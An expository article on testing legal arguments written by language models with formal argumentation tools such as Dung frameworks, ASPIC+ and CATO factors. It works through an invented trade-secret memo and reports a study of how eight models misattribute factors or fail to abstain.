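# Checking language model legal arguments with formal argumentation methods

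## Legal arguments, their defeaters and the formal models of them

A legal argument starts from facts, rules and earlier decisions and ends in a conclusion about someone's rights, duties or guilt. The conclusion is usually provisional, because an exception, a contrary precedent or a fact that comes out later can remove its support. Such arguments are *defeasible*, and whatever removes the support is a *defeater*.

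AI and law researchers have built computer models of legal argument since the 1970s. Their later models include methods for computing which arguments survive objections, an approach called formal argumentation. Large language models can now write legal arguments, and several research groups have tried to check those arguments with the older formal tools.

### Three faults

*Doctrinal conflation* treats two legal concepts or tests as one, so that whatever satisfies one seems to satisfy the other. Suppose a prosecutor argues that the accused had the burden on self-defence, that the evidence is evenly balanced, and that the plea therefore fails. As Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues explain in *Computational Models of Legal Argument*, a survey of the field, criminal courts usually require the accused only to produce some evidence of self-defence (the burden of production). Once the accused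 has done so, the prosecution has to prove that there was no self-defence (the burden of persuasion). The prosecutor confuses the two because both are called burdens, and so concludes that the plea fails when it should succeed.

An *unsupported inference* is a step that no accepted rule, precedent or pattern of argument justifies. A plausible-sounding example from a trade-secret case is "The defendant never signed a non-disclosure agreement, which counts in the defendant's favour." A signed agreement is a reason to find for the plaintiff, the company that says someone took its secret. But Bench-Capon and colleagues note that the absence of an agreement does not by itself help the defendant.

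A *missing defeater* is an exception, contrary authority or adverse fact that bears on the conclusion but is absent from the argument. For example, "The buyer accepted the seller's offer, so the contract binds her" is a good argument until one learns that she was insane when she accepted, because insanity is an exception in Dutch and Italian law.

All three read well. In the contract example every sentence is true, but the argument omits the buyer's illness, and a reader who doesn't know about it has nothing in the text to object to. The unsupported step is hard to notice for a different reason. The legal theorist Sartor explains in *Argumentation in AI and law* that everyday arguments leave out premises, most often the rule. For example, a police officer who tells a driver that she owes 100 euros because she drove at 80 km/h expects her to infer that the limit was 50 and that anyone who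 exceeds it by more than 20 owes 100 euros. Because readers routinely fill such gaps, a step with no rule behind it looks just like a step whose rule was left unstated, and polished wording gives them no cue to check which it is. This is true whether a person or a language model wrote the argument.

### Why deduction is not enough

In legal reasoning, a new premise can often defeat a conclusion that followed without it. From a criminal act and a guilty mind, a court concludes that the accused deserves punishment. If self-defence is added to these premises, the court has to withdraw the conclusion, even though the original premises still hold. Ordinary deductive logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises S₀ also follows from any larger set S₀ ∪ S₁. This is a problem for the obvious way to check an argument by machine, which is to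 translate it into logic and see whether the conclusion follows.

Burdens of proof are another source of the problem besides exceptions, because the same balanced evidence leads to different results depending on who had to persuade the court. If the evidence of self-defence is balanced, the court usually acquits the accused. But in Dutch and Italian contract law, a party who claims insanity loses if the evidence for it is balanced. Legal rules also contradict one another, and lawyers have principles for preferring a higher authority's law to a lower one's, a specific law to a general one, and a recent law to an older one. Finally, a precedent supports a conclusion only until the other side *distinguishes* it by pointing to a difference that makes the old case a weaker guide to the new one.

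One can try to keep deduction by writing exceptions into the rules. If rule A → C has an exception B, rewriting it as A ∧ ¬B → C ("if A and not B, then C") restores consistency. Sartor reports that some researchers defended this approach, and deductive systems do work in areas such as tax and social security, where the rules are many but undisputed. But each newly discovered exception means revising every rule it affects, and the formal rules come to resemble the statute less and less. Deriving C also now requires establishing ¬B, so a rule with ten exceptions requires establishing ten negative facts that no party may have thought to raise.

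Logic programming, in which a program consists of rules and facts, removes the need to prove negative facts. In the language Prolog, the expression "not B" holds whenever every attempt to prove B fails. A rule can then be written as "there is murder if there is intentional killing and not justification." Given an intentional killing, the program concludes murder until someone adds information that establishes justification. Prolog handles rules and exceptions well, but a legal dispute also contains reasons that directly conflict, reasons for preferring one of the conflicting reasons, and reasons for thinking that a rule does not apply at all. To model these, researchers turned from single chains of inference to whole arguments and the conflicts between them.

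### Dung's argumentation frameworks

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) is the most influential work in this direction. It sets aside the content of arguments and defines when an argument is acceptable, given the arguments that attack it. An *argumentation framework* is a pair (Args, Att), where Args is a set of arguments and Att is a set of ordered pairs (X, Y), each meaning that X attacks Y. Drawn as a graph, the arguments are dots and the attacks are arrows.

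A set S of arguments *defends* an argument X if, for every Y that attacks X, some member of S attacks Y. Every set, including the empty set, therefore defends an argument that has no attackers. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The *grounded extension* is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged (the least fixpoint of F). For a finite graph, we can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F repeatedly until the set stops growing.

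Take the insane buyer again, with three arguments:

- **A**: There was an offer and an acceptance, so the contract binds the buyer.
- **B**: A psychiatrist's report states that the buyer was insane when she accepted, so the exception applies.
- **C**: The psychiatrist never examined the buyer, so the report is no ground for a finding about her state of mind.

C attacks B, and B attacks A. The computation runs as follows.

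1. F(∅) = {C}. Only C has no attackers.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. The one attacker of A is B, and C attacks B.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. Nothing changes, so this is the grounded extension.

In this example, argument A concludes that the contract binds the buyer, B attacks A, and C attacks B. With all three in the graph, A is accepted and the contract binds the buyer. If C is deleted, the same procedure gives {B}, and the contract does not bind the buyer. If B is deleted as well, A is accepted because no argument attacks it. The status of A therefore depends entirely on which other arguments are in the graph. This makes a missing defeater a difficult fault for a formal check, because a program that receives only A will accept it.

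Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, but it may be empty. If we replace C with C′, the report of another psychiatrist who found the buyer sane, and the two reports carry equal weight, then B and C′ attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty. Other definitions of acceptability are less cautious. Preferred extensions are the maximal sets that contain no internal attack and defend all their members. Here they are {A, C′} and {B}, one for each way of resolving the conflict.

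Bench-Capon and colleagues use a version of this case to show where Dung's theory and the law give different results. The party who claims insanity must prove it, so when the evidence is balanced the claim fails and the contract stands. But the grounded extension is empty, so it contains no argument for the contract. Researchers have proposed several repairs, including Carneades, a system that gives each statement its own standard of proof and weighs arguments numerically. Without such a repair, an argument that is not in the grounded extension may still win in court, and anyone who infers a verdict from the graph needs to know who had the burden of persuasion.

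### ASPIC+: building the arguments and the attacks

ASPIC+ uses explicit definitions to build the arguments and attacks in an argument graph from premises and rules. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) sets out these definitions in full. Strictly speaking, ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying systems, since it leaves open the choice of logical language and rules.

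The model starts with a formal language, a record of which sentences conflict with which, a set of rules, and a knowledge base of premises. A *strict* rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, means that anyone who accepts the antecedents must always accept ψ. A *defeasible* rule, written φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, means that they must accept ψ unless there is good reason not to. Every defeasible rule has a name, so that other arguments can deny that the rule applies. The premises are either axioms, which cannot be attacked, or ordinary premises, which can.

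An argument is then a tree, and it can be formed in only two ways. Each premise in the knowledge base is an argument for itself. If the conclusions of some arguments match the antecedents of a rule, joining those arguments by the rule gives a larger argument for the rule's consequent, with the smaller ones as subarguments.

This example adapts Sartor's case of Lisa, a speeding driver, to show more parts of the formal model. An officer declares that she drove at 80 km/h (an ordinary premise). What police officers declare is presumably true, so she drove at 80 (a defeasible step). The limit was 50 (an axiom), so she exceeded it by more than 20 (a strict step, because it is arithmetic). Anyone who does that presumably owes 100 euros, so Lisa owes 100 euros (another defeasible step). An opponent can attack this argument in three ways.

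| Attack | Target | Example against the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | An ordinary premise | The officer made no such declaration. |
| Rebuttal | The conclusion of a defeasible step | Lisa was preventing a greater harm, so she owes no fine. |
| Undercutting | The defeasible step itself | The officer's speed gun was faulty, so the declaration is no ground for believing that she drove at 80. |

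An attack on any subargument counts as an attack on the whole argument. The opponent cannot attack the arithmetic, however, because it is a strict step, and the conclusion of a strict step is only as doubtful as its inputs. To deny that Lisa was more than 20 over the limit, the opponent must contest her speed or the officer's statement.

The undercutter in the table is only a claim that this particular reason for thinking Lisa was doing 80 is worthless. She may well have been driving that fast. In much of cross-examination, lawyers aim only to discredit a reason in this way.

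ASPIC+ uses a preference ordering over arguments to identify attacks that fail because the attacker is too weak. X ≺ Y means that X is strictly weaker than Y. If X rebuts or undermines Y at the subargument Y′, then X *defeats* Y unless X ≺ Y′. Undercutting attacks always succeed as defeats, whatever the ordering. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercutter already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference, so it would be contradictory to let a ranking of the arguments overrule it. Attacks on Prolog-style assumptions, which hold only as long as nobody proves the opposite, also succeed whatever the ordering. The program then computes the grounded extension as before, using defeats as the arrows.

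The argument for the fine and the argument from necessity rebut each other. With no preference between them, each defeats the other, so the grounded extension contains neither. But the necessity rule is an exception to the speeding rule, and exceptions take priority. Sartor compares the last rule in each argument, a method called the last-link principle. On that comparison the necessity argument is stronger, so it defeats the argument for the fine, and Lisa pays nothing. The prosecution then adds that the only harm she was preventing was a late arrival at a business meeting, which the necessity rule does not cover. This is an undercutter, so its success does not depend on how the necessity argument ranks. The necessity argument is defeated and the argument for the fine is reinstated, just as A was reinstated when C defeated B.

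How well these methods help with a bad argument depends on the language, rules and knowledge base that someone has given the program. Sartor states explicitly that such a method tests whether the premises support the conclusion, not whether the premises are acceptable. If no rule leads from "no non-disclosure agreement" to "a reason for the defendant", the program cannot build the argument, which reveals that the inference is unsupported. But a careless encoder may add the rule that the prose seemed to assume, and the program can then build the argument. The program can find the insanity defeater only if its knowledge base contains the exception and the medical facts, and it can distinguish the two burdens of proof only if the encoder gave them different names.

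### Arguing from precedent: HYPO and CATO

Many legal arguments start from a decided case instead of a rule, and the models of these arguments developed separately. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments for both sides of US trade-secret disputes. HYPO represented a case by *dimensions*, such as how strictly the plaintiff had guarded the information, each ranging from most favourable to the plaintiff to most favourable to the defendant. In the 1990s Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced dimensions with *factors*, which are standard fact patterns that each favour one side. A case either has a factor or lacks it.

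*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists CATO's twenty-six factors in a table, thirteen for each side. F6, security measures, favours the plaintiff. F16, that others could work out the information by reverse engineering, favours the defendant. The absence of a factor generally favours neither side. The one exception is security measures, for which CATO has a separate factor, F19, that applies when the plaintiff took none. A plaintiff who took a few half-hearted precautions may get neither F6 nor F19. The only factor for a non-disclosure agreement is F4, which favours the plaintiff and has no counterpart for the defendant, so CATO's factors do not support the bad argument about the unsigned agreement.

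Bench-Capon works with two precedents and one new case, to which he gives mnemonic names:

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Plaintiff | F6 security measures; F26 deception | F10 disclosed to outsiders; F24 obtainable elsewhere |
| NoMeasures | Defendant | F2 bribed an employee | F10 disclosed to outsiders; F24 obtainable elsewhere |
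| Bribed | Undecided | F2 bribed an employee; F6 security measures | F10 disclosed to outsiders; F16 open to reverse engineering |

The argument over Bribed has three steps. First, the plaintiff *cites* the precedent decided for the plaintiff that shares the most factors with the new case, whichever side those factors favour. That precedent is Deceived, which shares F6 and F10.

The defendant *responds*, either with a counterexample or by distinguishing the precedent. NoMeasures works as a counterexample because the defendant won it and it shares F2 and F10 with Bribed, which makes it as close to Bribed as Deceived is. The defendant can also distinguish Deceived because it involved deception, which Bribed does not, and because competitors could have reverse-engineered the product in Bribed but not in Deceived.

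The plaintiff then *rebuts* by distinguishing NoMeasures, since the plaintiff in Bribed took security measures. The plaintiff also argues that the lack of deception matters little, because bribery is also an improper way of getting a secret. Finally, the possibility of reverse engineering is much the same weakness as the information being available elsewhere, and the plaintiff in Deceived won despite that.

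A difference between two cases is a distinction only if it weakens the precedent. This happens when the precedent had a factor for its winner that the new case lacks, or when the new case has a factor for the precedent's loser that the precedent lacked. Bribed also differs from Deceived in that it involved a bribe and the information was not obtainable elsewhere. Both differences make the plaintiff's position stronger than it was in Deceived, so a defendant who raised them would help the plaintiff.

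CATO also arranges its factors in a hierarchy, with legal issues at the top. In trade-secret law the two main issues are whether the information was a trade secret (the defendant has the burden of showing that it was not) and whether the defendant misappropriated it (the plaintiff has the burden of showing that it was misappropriated). One factor can substitute for another, or cancel it, only if they share an ancestor in the hierarchy, and the closer that ancestor is, the more persuasive the move. Bench-Capon shows that formal definitions that ignore issues also generate the rebuttal that bribery cancels the possibility of reverse engineering. This is silly, because bribery bears on how the defendant got the information, while reverse engineering bears on how secret it was to begin with. An argument that offers the bribe as proof of secrecy makes the same mistake and is a clear case of doctrinal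 conflation.

HYPO left the choice between the two sides' arguments to its user. Later researchers connected precedents to rules and preferences so that a program could evaluate them as well. In the method that Bench-Capon and colleagues describe, a precedent gives two defeasible rules, one from all the plaintiff's factors to a win for the plaintiff and one from all the defendant's factors to a win for the defendant. The outcome of the case shows which rule is stronger. Deceived therefore yields

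F6 ∧ F26 ⇒ plaintiff, F10 ∧ F24 ⇒ defendant,

with a preference for the plaintiff's rule. A precedent settles a new case outright if the new case has at least all the factors that favoured the winner and no additional factor for the loser. Bribed misses on both counts, as it lacks F26 and adds F16. The plaintiff may still cite Deceived and may still win, but the precedent does not force the result. In 2015 Prakken and others formalised CATO's moves in ASPIC+, which put arguments from precedent into the same graphs as arguments from rules.

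### What people had to supply

Before any of these programs could run, a person had to read the law and the cases and write them down in the program's terms. For CATO, that meant choosing the twenty-six factors, stating the conditions for each, building the hierarchy, and deciding which factors each case had. For a statute, it meant turning sections into rules. The user of a program that applies a statute typically also has to decide whether the statute's own terms hold, for example whether there was a "breach of confidence", and as Bench-Capon and colleagues point out, only a user who knows the case law can do this reliably.

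This is the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. Sartor calls it the knowledge representation bottleneck and considers it the main reason the field's theoretical results have had no major impact on legal practice. He argues that formalising legal knowledge is expensive and that the result is often idiosyncratic or dubious. One exception is an argument-based system that the Dutch police use at scale to take in citizens' reports of online trade fraud. But it covers one kind of offence with a manageable set of concepts, so we can infer little from it about open-ended legal briefs.

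Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus measured the bottleneck with Issue-Based Prediction, a successor to CATO that they built to predict the outcomes of trade-secret cases. When people assigned the factors, it was right 92% of the time and beat eleven other predictors. When a program, SMILE, assigned them from a description of the facts in ordinary language, accuracy fell to 64%. The legal model was the same in both runs, so the drop came from the way the factors were assigned.

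The 92% may slightly overstate how well the logic works, since a person who assigns factors to a decided case can usually see how the judge reasoned. The 64% is certainly out of date as a measure of what programs can do with text, because it dates from 2009 and language technology has improved greatly since then. But a more recent model of the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, which reproduced the court's outcome in 97% of forty cases, still relied on people to identify the factors in each case.

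Sartor suggests that language models could do this work, extracting premises and arguments from legal sources and formalising them. They interpret text far better than SMILE did. But their own arguments are the ones that need checking, and a symbolic engine will compute a verdict from a wrong factor just as it would from a correct one.

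## A formal check worked through on one trade-secret argument

Here is an invented example. Halden makes controllers for industrial pumps and treats its calibration method as a trade secret. Brack, a competitor, starts selling a controller that uses the same method, and Halden sues under the US federal trade-secret statute. Brack's lawyer writes in a memo:

> Any competent engineer could reverse-engineer Halden's controller. Brack therefore acquired the calibration method lawfully and is not liable for misappropriation.

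The conclusion may even be right. But "therefore" joins two questions that the statute keeps apart.

### What Brack could have done and what it did

Under *§1839. Definitions*, in the United States Code (2021), information is a trade secret only if, among other things, it draws value from "not being readily ascertainable through proper means" by others who could profit from it. This condition applies to the information itself, so if any competitor could easily work the method out, it is not a trade secret, whatever Brack did.

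Misappropriation depends on conduct. In the simplest case, someone acquires a secret knowing that it was obtained by improper means, which include theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy but not reverse engineering. So if Brack took a controller apart and worked out the method, it used proper means. But being able to do this doesn't rule out that Brack bribed someone instead.

Real lawyers confuse these questions too. Three senior engineers left the chip-equipment maker Comet for its competitor XP Power in 2018, taking thousands of confidential documents, and a jury later awarded Comet $40 million. The Ninth Circuit, in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), threw out the award and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jury that XP must prove the secrets were readily ascertainable, whereas the federal statute requires the plaintiff to prove that they were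 not. The appeals court saw ample evidence of misconduct, but held that a finding about what XP did could not establish whether XP or others could readily have ascertained the secrets. Comet's lawyers had made the opposite mistake to Brack's by telling the trial judge that a defendant could not escape liability by showing it could have found the information some other way.

This is federal law, and California's is different. Under the precedents the Ninth Circuit cites, ready ascertainability is a defence in California only if the defendant proves that they actually learned the information from the open sources. Anyone who encodes the law for a program therefore has to choose which law to encode.

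"Could reverse-engineer" also does not amount to "readily ascertainable". In *AvidAir Helicopter Supply, Inc. v. Rolls-Royce Corporation* (2011), the Eighth Circuit ruled against a repair shop that had obtained Rolls-Royce's revised engine-overhaul instructions without permission. Applying state law, the court held that information can be a secret even if others could eventually work it out, as long as duplicating it would take a substantial investment of time, effort and energy.

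A lawyer could therefore repair the memo by arguing that an engineer could work the method out in an afternoon, so it is readily ascertainable and there was no secret to misappropriate. The memo doesn't include that fact about effort, and some courts would treat it as only one consideration. Bench-Capon quotes an Alabama decision, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, in which the court protected the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade despite evidence that others could easily copy it.

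CATO also has separate factors for the two facts, F16 for information that others could reverse-engineer and F25 for a defendant who actually did so. In Bench-Capon's tree of issues, F16 bears on whether the information was valuable enough to be a secret, while F25 bears on whether the defendant did anything wrong.

### Encoding the memo

Two defeasible rules are enough to test the memo as written:

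- r₁: reverse-engineered ⇒ proper means
- r₂: proper means ⇒ no misappropriation

Rule r₁ comes from the statute's definition of improper means, and r₂ is a rough reading of its definition of misappropriation. The knowledge base contains the memo's only fact, "reverse-engineerable".

The program starts with "reverse-engineerable" and searches for a rule that applies. Rule r₁ requires "reverse-engineered", which the program treats as an unrelated symbol. Rule r₂ requires "proper means", which nothing has established. The program therefore stops without producing an argument for "no misappropriation".

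If the program reports only that the conclusion is not in the grounded extension, the user can't tell whether an opponent defeated the argument for it or no such argument existed. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) describes a more informative set of labels, which other researchers had devised for a system with applications to online fraud. A claim is *unsatisfiable* if there is no argument for it, *defended* if the grounded extension contains an argument for it, *out* if the grounded extension attacks every argument for it, and *blocked* in all remaining cases. The memo's conclusion is unsatisfiable. To find the bad step, the program can compare each "therefore" with the list of rules. The step from "proper means" to "no misappropriation" matches r₂, but the step from "reverse-engineerable" to "proper means" matches no rule, so the program flags it.

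The flag does not mean that Brack is liable, since the repaired argument might still succeed. The flag might also be a false alarm. The comments to the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985), a model for state statutes, list five proper ways to learn a secret, including reading it in published literature. If the memo had stated that Brack found the method in a trade journal, the program would have flagged that step too, because nobody had entered a rule for it.

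### When the translator uses one symbol

Now suppose that the translator, whether a person or a language model, writes "reverse engineering" both for the memo's "could reverse-engineer" and for the condition of r₁. The program then builds this argument:

reverse engineering ⇒ proper means ⇒ no misappropriation

No other argument attacks this argument, so it enters the grounded extension and the faulty memo passes the check. The conflation happened in the translation, and a reader who sees only the verdict cannot detect it.

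Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three small open models, and these identified almost perfectly which passages contained each of CATO's twenty-six factors. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result doesn't show whether the models had learned the legal concept or just the vocabulary.

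Zhang and Ashley also looked for the single internal feature that best identified each factor. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 was the best for both F16 and F25, while the two larger models had a different feature for each factor. The shared feature suggests that a system can detect talk of reverse engineering without separating "could" from "did". This is weak evidence about what a frontier model would write when translating a memo, but the translation experiments discussed later measure such errors directly.

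### When Brack did reverse-engineer the product

Change the facts, so that Brack's engineers really did take a Halden controller apart and work out the method. The knowledge base now contains "reverse-engineered", and the program can build an argument for Brack:

- **A**: Brack reverse-engineered the controller ⇒ proper means ⇒ no misappropriation.

Halden replies that the controller was a confidential sample, which a distributor handed over in breach of a duty of secrecy. This matters because, according to the drafters of the Uniform Act, reverse engineering is lawful only if the person acquired the product by fair and honest means, such as buying it on the open market. IPWatchdog's *Reverse Engineering, ‘Readily Ascertainable’, and the Burden of Proof* (2026), a commentary on the Comet decision, warns defendants of the same requirement.

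- **B**: Halden alleges a breach ⇒ the sample came from a breach ⇒ r₁ does not apply.

B undercuts A at the step from reverse engineering to proper means, but it doesn't conclude that Brack used improper means. Halden could try to show that with a further argument, since the statute lists inducing a breach of secrecy as improper means.

Brack then produces a purchase record:

- **C**: An invoice shows that Brack bought the controller on the open market ⇒ the sample did not come from a breach.

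C contradicts B's intermediate conclusion. The encoder ranks the rule about invoices above the rule about allegations, so C defeats B, and the allegation of breach cannot defeat C.

The table gives the result for each set of arguments. It leaves out one-premise arguments and the intermediate arguments inside A and B.

| What the program has | Grounded extension | Status of "no misappropriation" |
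|---|---|---|
| Only "reverse-engineerable" | Empty | Unsatisfiable |
| A | {A} | Defended |
| A and B | {B} | Out |
| A, B and C, with the invoice preferred | {C, A} | Defended |
| A, B and C, with no preference | Empty | Blocked |

When all three arguments and the preference are included, only C has no defeater, so the first pass gives {C}. C defends A by defeating B, so the second pass gives {C, A}, and a third pass adds no further arguments.

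The last row depends on an argument that the table leaves out, a smaller argument within B that concludes the sample came from a breach. Without a preference, that smaller argument and C defeat each other, so neither gets into the grounded extension and A remains undefended. A program that kept only the three complete arguments would find no attacker of C and would wrongly accept A.

A small choice in the encoding can also reverse the outcome. Suppose the translator enters "the sample came from a breach" as a plain premise, without the step from allegation to fact. Under the last-link ordering, which Modgil and Prakken define in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, an argument with no defeasible step outranks any argument that has one. C has a defeasible step, from the invoice to the absence of a breach, so its attack on the allegation fails. The allegation now defeats C,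 so B is accepted and A is rejected. This happens even if the translator ranked the invoice as more reliable than Halden's unproved allegation.

### What the engine needs for each fault

The engine can expose the doctrinal conflation only if it has separate symbols for "could" and "did", rules that connect each symbol to its own legal question, and a translation that matches the memo's words to the right symbol. Even then, it reports only an unsupported step. To identify the fault as a conflation, it would also need something like Bench-Capon's tree, from which a program could work out that the memo uses a fact about secrecy to answer a question about conduct.

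The check exposes an unsupported inference if the rule list covers the accepted ways of reaching the conclusion and the translator does not add the rule that the memo lacks. If the translator encodes the memo's "therefore" as a new rule, "reverse-engineerable ⇒ proper means", the memo passes even though "could reverse-engineer" and "did reverse-engineer" have separate symbols.

To find a missing defeater, as with the buyer's insanity, the engine needs both the exception and the fact that triggers it. Here, it cannot build B from the rule about breach unless a breach is alleged, and the allegation about the sample attacks nothing in A unless a rule links a breach to r₁. An encoder could easily omit that rule, because the federal definition excludes reverse engineering from improper means without mentioning how the person got the product.

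Standard ASPIC+ cannot represent information that may arrive later. An extension described in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) offers a partial remedy by adding a list of *queryables*, statements not yet known to be true or false. The program can then test whether a conclusion is *stable*, meaning that no consistent addition from the list would change its status. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues study stability, and which additions are relevant, in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*. If Halden's allegation is on the list and the rules for B are in place, A's conclusion is defended but unstable, so Brack's lawyer has a reason to ask where the controller came from before relying on A.

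But the test varies only the facts. In the structured version that Mailly and Rossit describe, the rules stay fixed, and in their own abstract version, every future argument comes from a universe specified in advance. So a program can report a conclusion as stable when its rules omit the exception that would defeat that conclusion.

Rule r₂ has this problem. Under the statute, a person who learned a secret without using improper means can still misappropriate it by using it without consent, if the circumstances created a duty to limit its use. Suppose Brack's invoice came with an agreement restricting how Brack could use anything it learned from the controller. A court might well find such a duty. The program would still return {C, A}, even if the agreement were added to the knowledge base, because no rule mentions it. A reader can't tell from the output whether the law has no such exception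 or nobody entered it.

More careful encoding would fix r₂, but it could not guarantee that the list of exceptions was complete. The statute's definition of improper means starts with "includes", and the official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act quotes an older statement of the law: "A complete catalogue of improper means is not possible." The comment cites *du Pont v. Christopher*, a 1970 case about a flight over a competitor's half-built plant to learn its layout. The flight was otherwise lawful, but the court held that it was an improper way to get the secret. An engine loaded with only the listed wrongs, such as theft and bribery, would have produced no objection to the flight.

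## Testing whether arguments from precedent have support

An argument from precedent can be easier to check than Brack's memo, which required a set of rules and a careful translation. If someone has already described the cases by their factors, a program only has to compare the lists of factors.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, built a check of this kind and ran it on eight language models. They used HYPO's three-step argument both to prompt the models and to mark their answers. Ashley (2026), in *Employing LLMs and GenAI to Model Case-based Legal Argumentation*, an overview of work at the same Pittsburgh laboratory, explains this approach by saying that hand-built models of legal knowledge are "passé" but their argument schemes can still guide a language model.

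### The three-step task

The model receives a current case and two precedents as lists of factors, along with the winner of each precedent. It then writes the citation, response and rebuttal, as in the Bribed example, and cites for each side the precedent that side won. The defendant's response must distinguish the plaintiff's precedent and offer the other one as a counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the task with a small set of three cases:

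| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current case | Undecided | F4 agreed not to disclose | F5 agreement not specific; F23 waiver of confidentiality |
| Plaintiff's precedent | Plaintiff | F2 bribed an employee; F4 agreed not to disclose | F16 open to reverse engineering |
| Defendant's precedent | Defendant | F2 bribed an employee; F12 restricted disclosures to outsiders | F5 agreement not specific |

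In a sound argument from these lists, the plaintiff cites the first precedent because the defendant had signed a non-disclosure agreement in both cases. The defendant replies that the earlier defendant had also bribed an employee, and that the current plaintiff, unlike the earlier one, has two weaknesses, an unspecific agreement and a waiver. The defendant then cites the second precedent, which shares the unspecific agreement. The plaintiff rebuts that the second precedent lacks F4, the defendant's promise not to disclose.

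### Three measures

Once a model has written its argument, GPT-4.1 reads it and lists the factors that it attributes to each case. A program compares these lists with the input. Let N be the number of factors in the input, added up over the three cases. Let H be the number of factors that the argument attributes to a case that lacks them, and U the number that it attributes correctly. Then

hallucination accuracy = (1 − H/N) × 100%

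factor recall = (U/N) × 100%

The third measure covers sets on which the model should decline to argue. If there are T of these and the model declines on A of them, then

abstention ratio = (A/T) × 100%

In the example, N is 9. If the argument includes the false claim that the current plaintiff took security measures, H is 1 and accuracy is 1 − 1/9, or 88.9%. The sound argument above contains no such error and uses six factors correctly: all three from the current case, F2 and F4 from the plaintiff's precedent, and F5 from the defendant's. Its recall is 6/9, or 66.7%.

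A sound argument can score well below 100% on recall. The three factors it leaves out are not distinctions, because the winner of the precedent overcame them, as with F16 in the case the plaintiff won. The side citing the precedent could use such a factor to strengthen the citation, but its instructions call only for shared factors.

Recall also gives decisive and trivial factors the same weight, so it is a crude measure of missing defeaters. It can detect when an argument omits an adverse fact listed in the input, but not when the lists are missing an exception.

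Accuracy is calculated by dividing by the number of factors in the input, not the number the argument mentions. An argument that mentioned only two factors and got one wrong would therefore still score 88.9%.

### What eight models did

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran three tests of thirty sets each. These sets were much larger than the example, with eleven to thirteen factors per case, or about 36 per set. The first test was the standard task. The second swapped the order of the precedents, so the model had to use the outcomes to work out which precedent to cite for each side. In the third, the current case shared no factor with either precedent. The first instruction in the prompt, marked as important, told the model to stop and say so in that situation.

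| Model | Accuracy, first test | Recall, first test | Accuracy, third test | Declined, third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.64% | 85.22% | 99.16% | 86.67% |
| Qwen-QWQ-32B | 91.73% | 61.40% | 90.08% | 56.67% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 96.96% | 53.95% | 94.35% | 50.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91.38% | 72.61% | 88.94% | 23.33% |
| Llama-3-70B | 96.36% | 77.51% | 91.55% | 3.33% |
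| GPT-4o-mini | 96.95% | 42.47% | 88.42% | 0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 96.45% | 69.47% | 86.69% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.39% | 64.63% | 84.91% | 0% |

When an argument was possible, the models mostly kept to the facts. Swapping the precedents made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 90% and 98%, but recall fell for every model except GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy looks better than it was because the model mentioned so few factors. On 36 factors, its scores in the first test correspond to about fifteen correct attributions and one false one, so roughly 7% of its attributions were wrong.

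The omissions included useful points. In one argument, Llama-3-8B omitted that an employee had brought development materials along in both the current case and the plaintiff's precedent, which favours the plaintiff. In the rebuttal, it also omitted that the current plaintiff, unlike the plaintiff in the defendant's precedent, had restricted what outsiders could disclose.

In the third test, GPT-4o declined on 26 of the 30 sets, while three models never declined. With only 30 sets, GPT-4o's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, but the gap between it and those three models is far too large to be chance.

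### Real facts with no basis for the analogy

The paper's small example for the third test has a current case with F6 (security measures) and F22 (invasive techniques). The precedent that the defendant won has F16 (open to reverse engineering) and F24 (obtainable elsewhere). Here is an invented argument for the defendant:

> The plaintiff took security measures. But in the earlier case competitors could reverse-engineer the product and get the information elsewhere, and the defendant won. The defendant should win here too.

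Every factor belongs to the case that the argument assigns it to, so hallucination accuracy is 100%. But neither of the facts that helped the earlier defendant is present in the current case, so the precedent gives this defendant nothing. The accuracy measure misses the problem because it compares the argument with each case separately. To find it, a program has to compare the two cases with each other:

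{F6, F22} ∩ {F16, F24} = ∅

This is an unsupported inference, and once the factors are in place, a program can detect it without even reading the argument.

GPT-4o made this mistake on one of the sets where it should have declined. It wrote that invasive techniques and deception were present in the current case and supported the plaintiff. Both factors were in the input, but neither precedent shared any factor with the current case.

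It's less clear how often models that should have declined wrote arguments without misattributing any factors. Zhang and colleagues write that the arguments produced in place of a refusal contained no misattributed factors, but their results contradict this. In the third test, the cases have no factors in common, so any argument that names a shared factor must be wrong about at least one case. The DeepSeek model made this error. It correctly reasoned that it should stop if there were no common factors, but then argued that security measures and knowledge of confidentiality were present in both cases. The three models that never declined had accuracies of 85% to 88%, which on 36 factors means four or five misplaced factors per argument. GPT-4o's 99.16% may also overstate its accuracy. If the average counts its 26 refusals as perfect scores, the four arguments it wrote average only about 94%.

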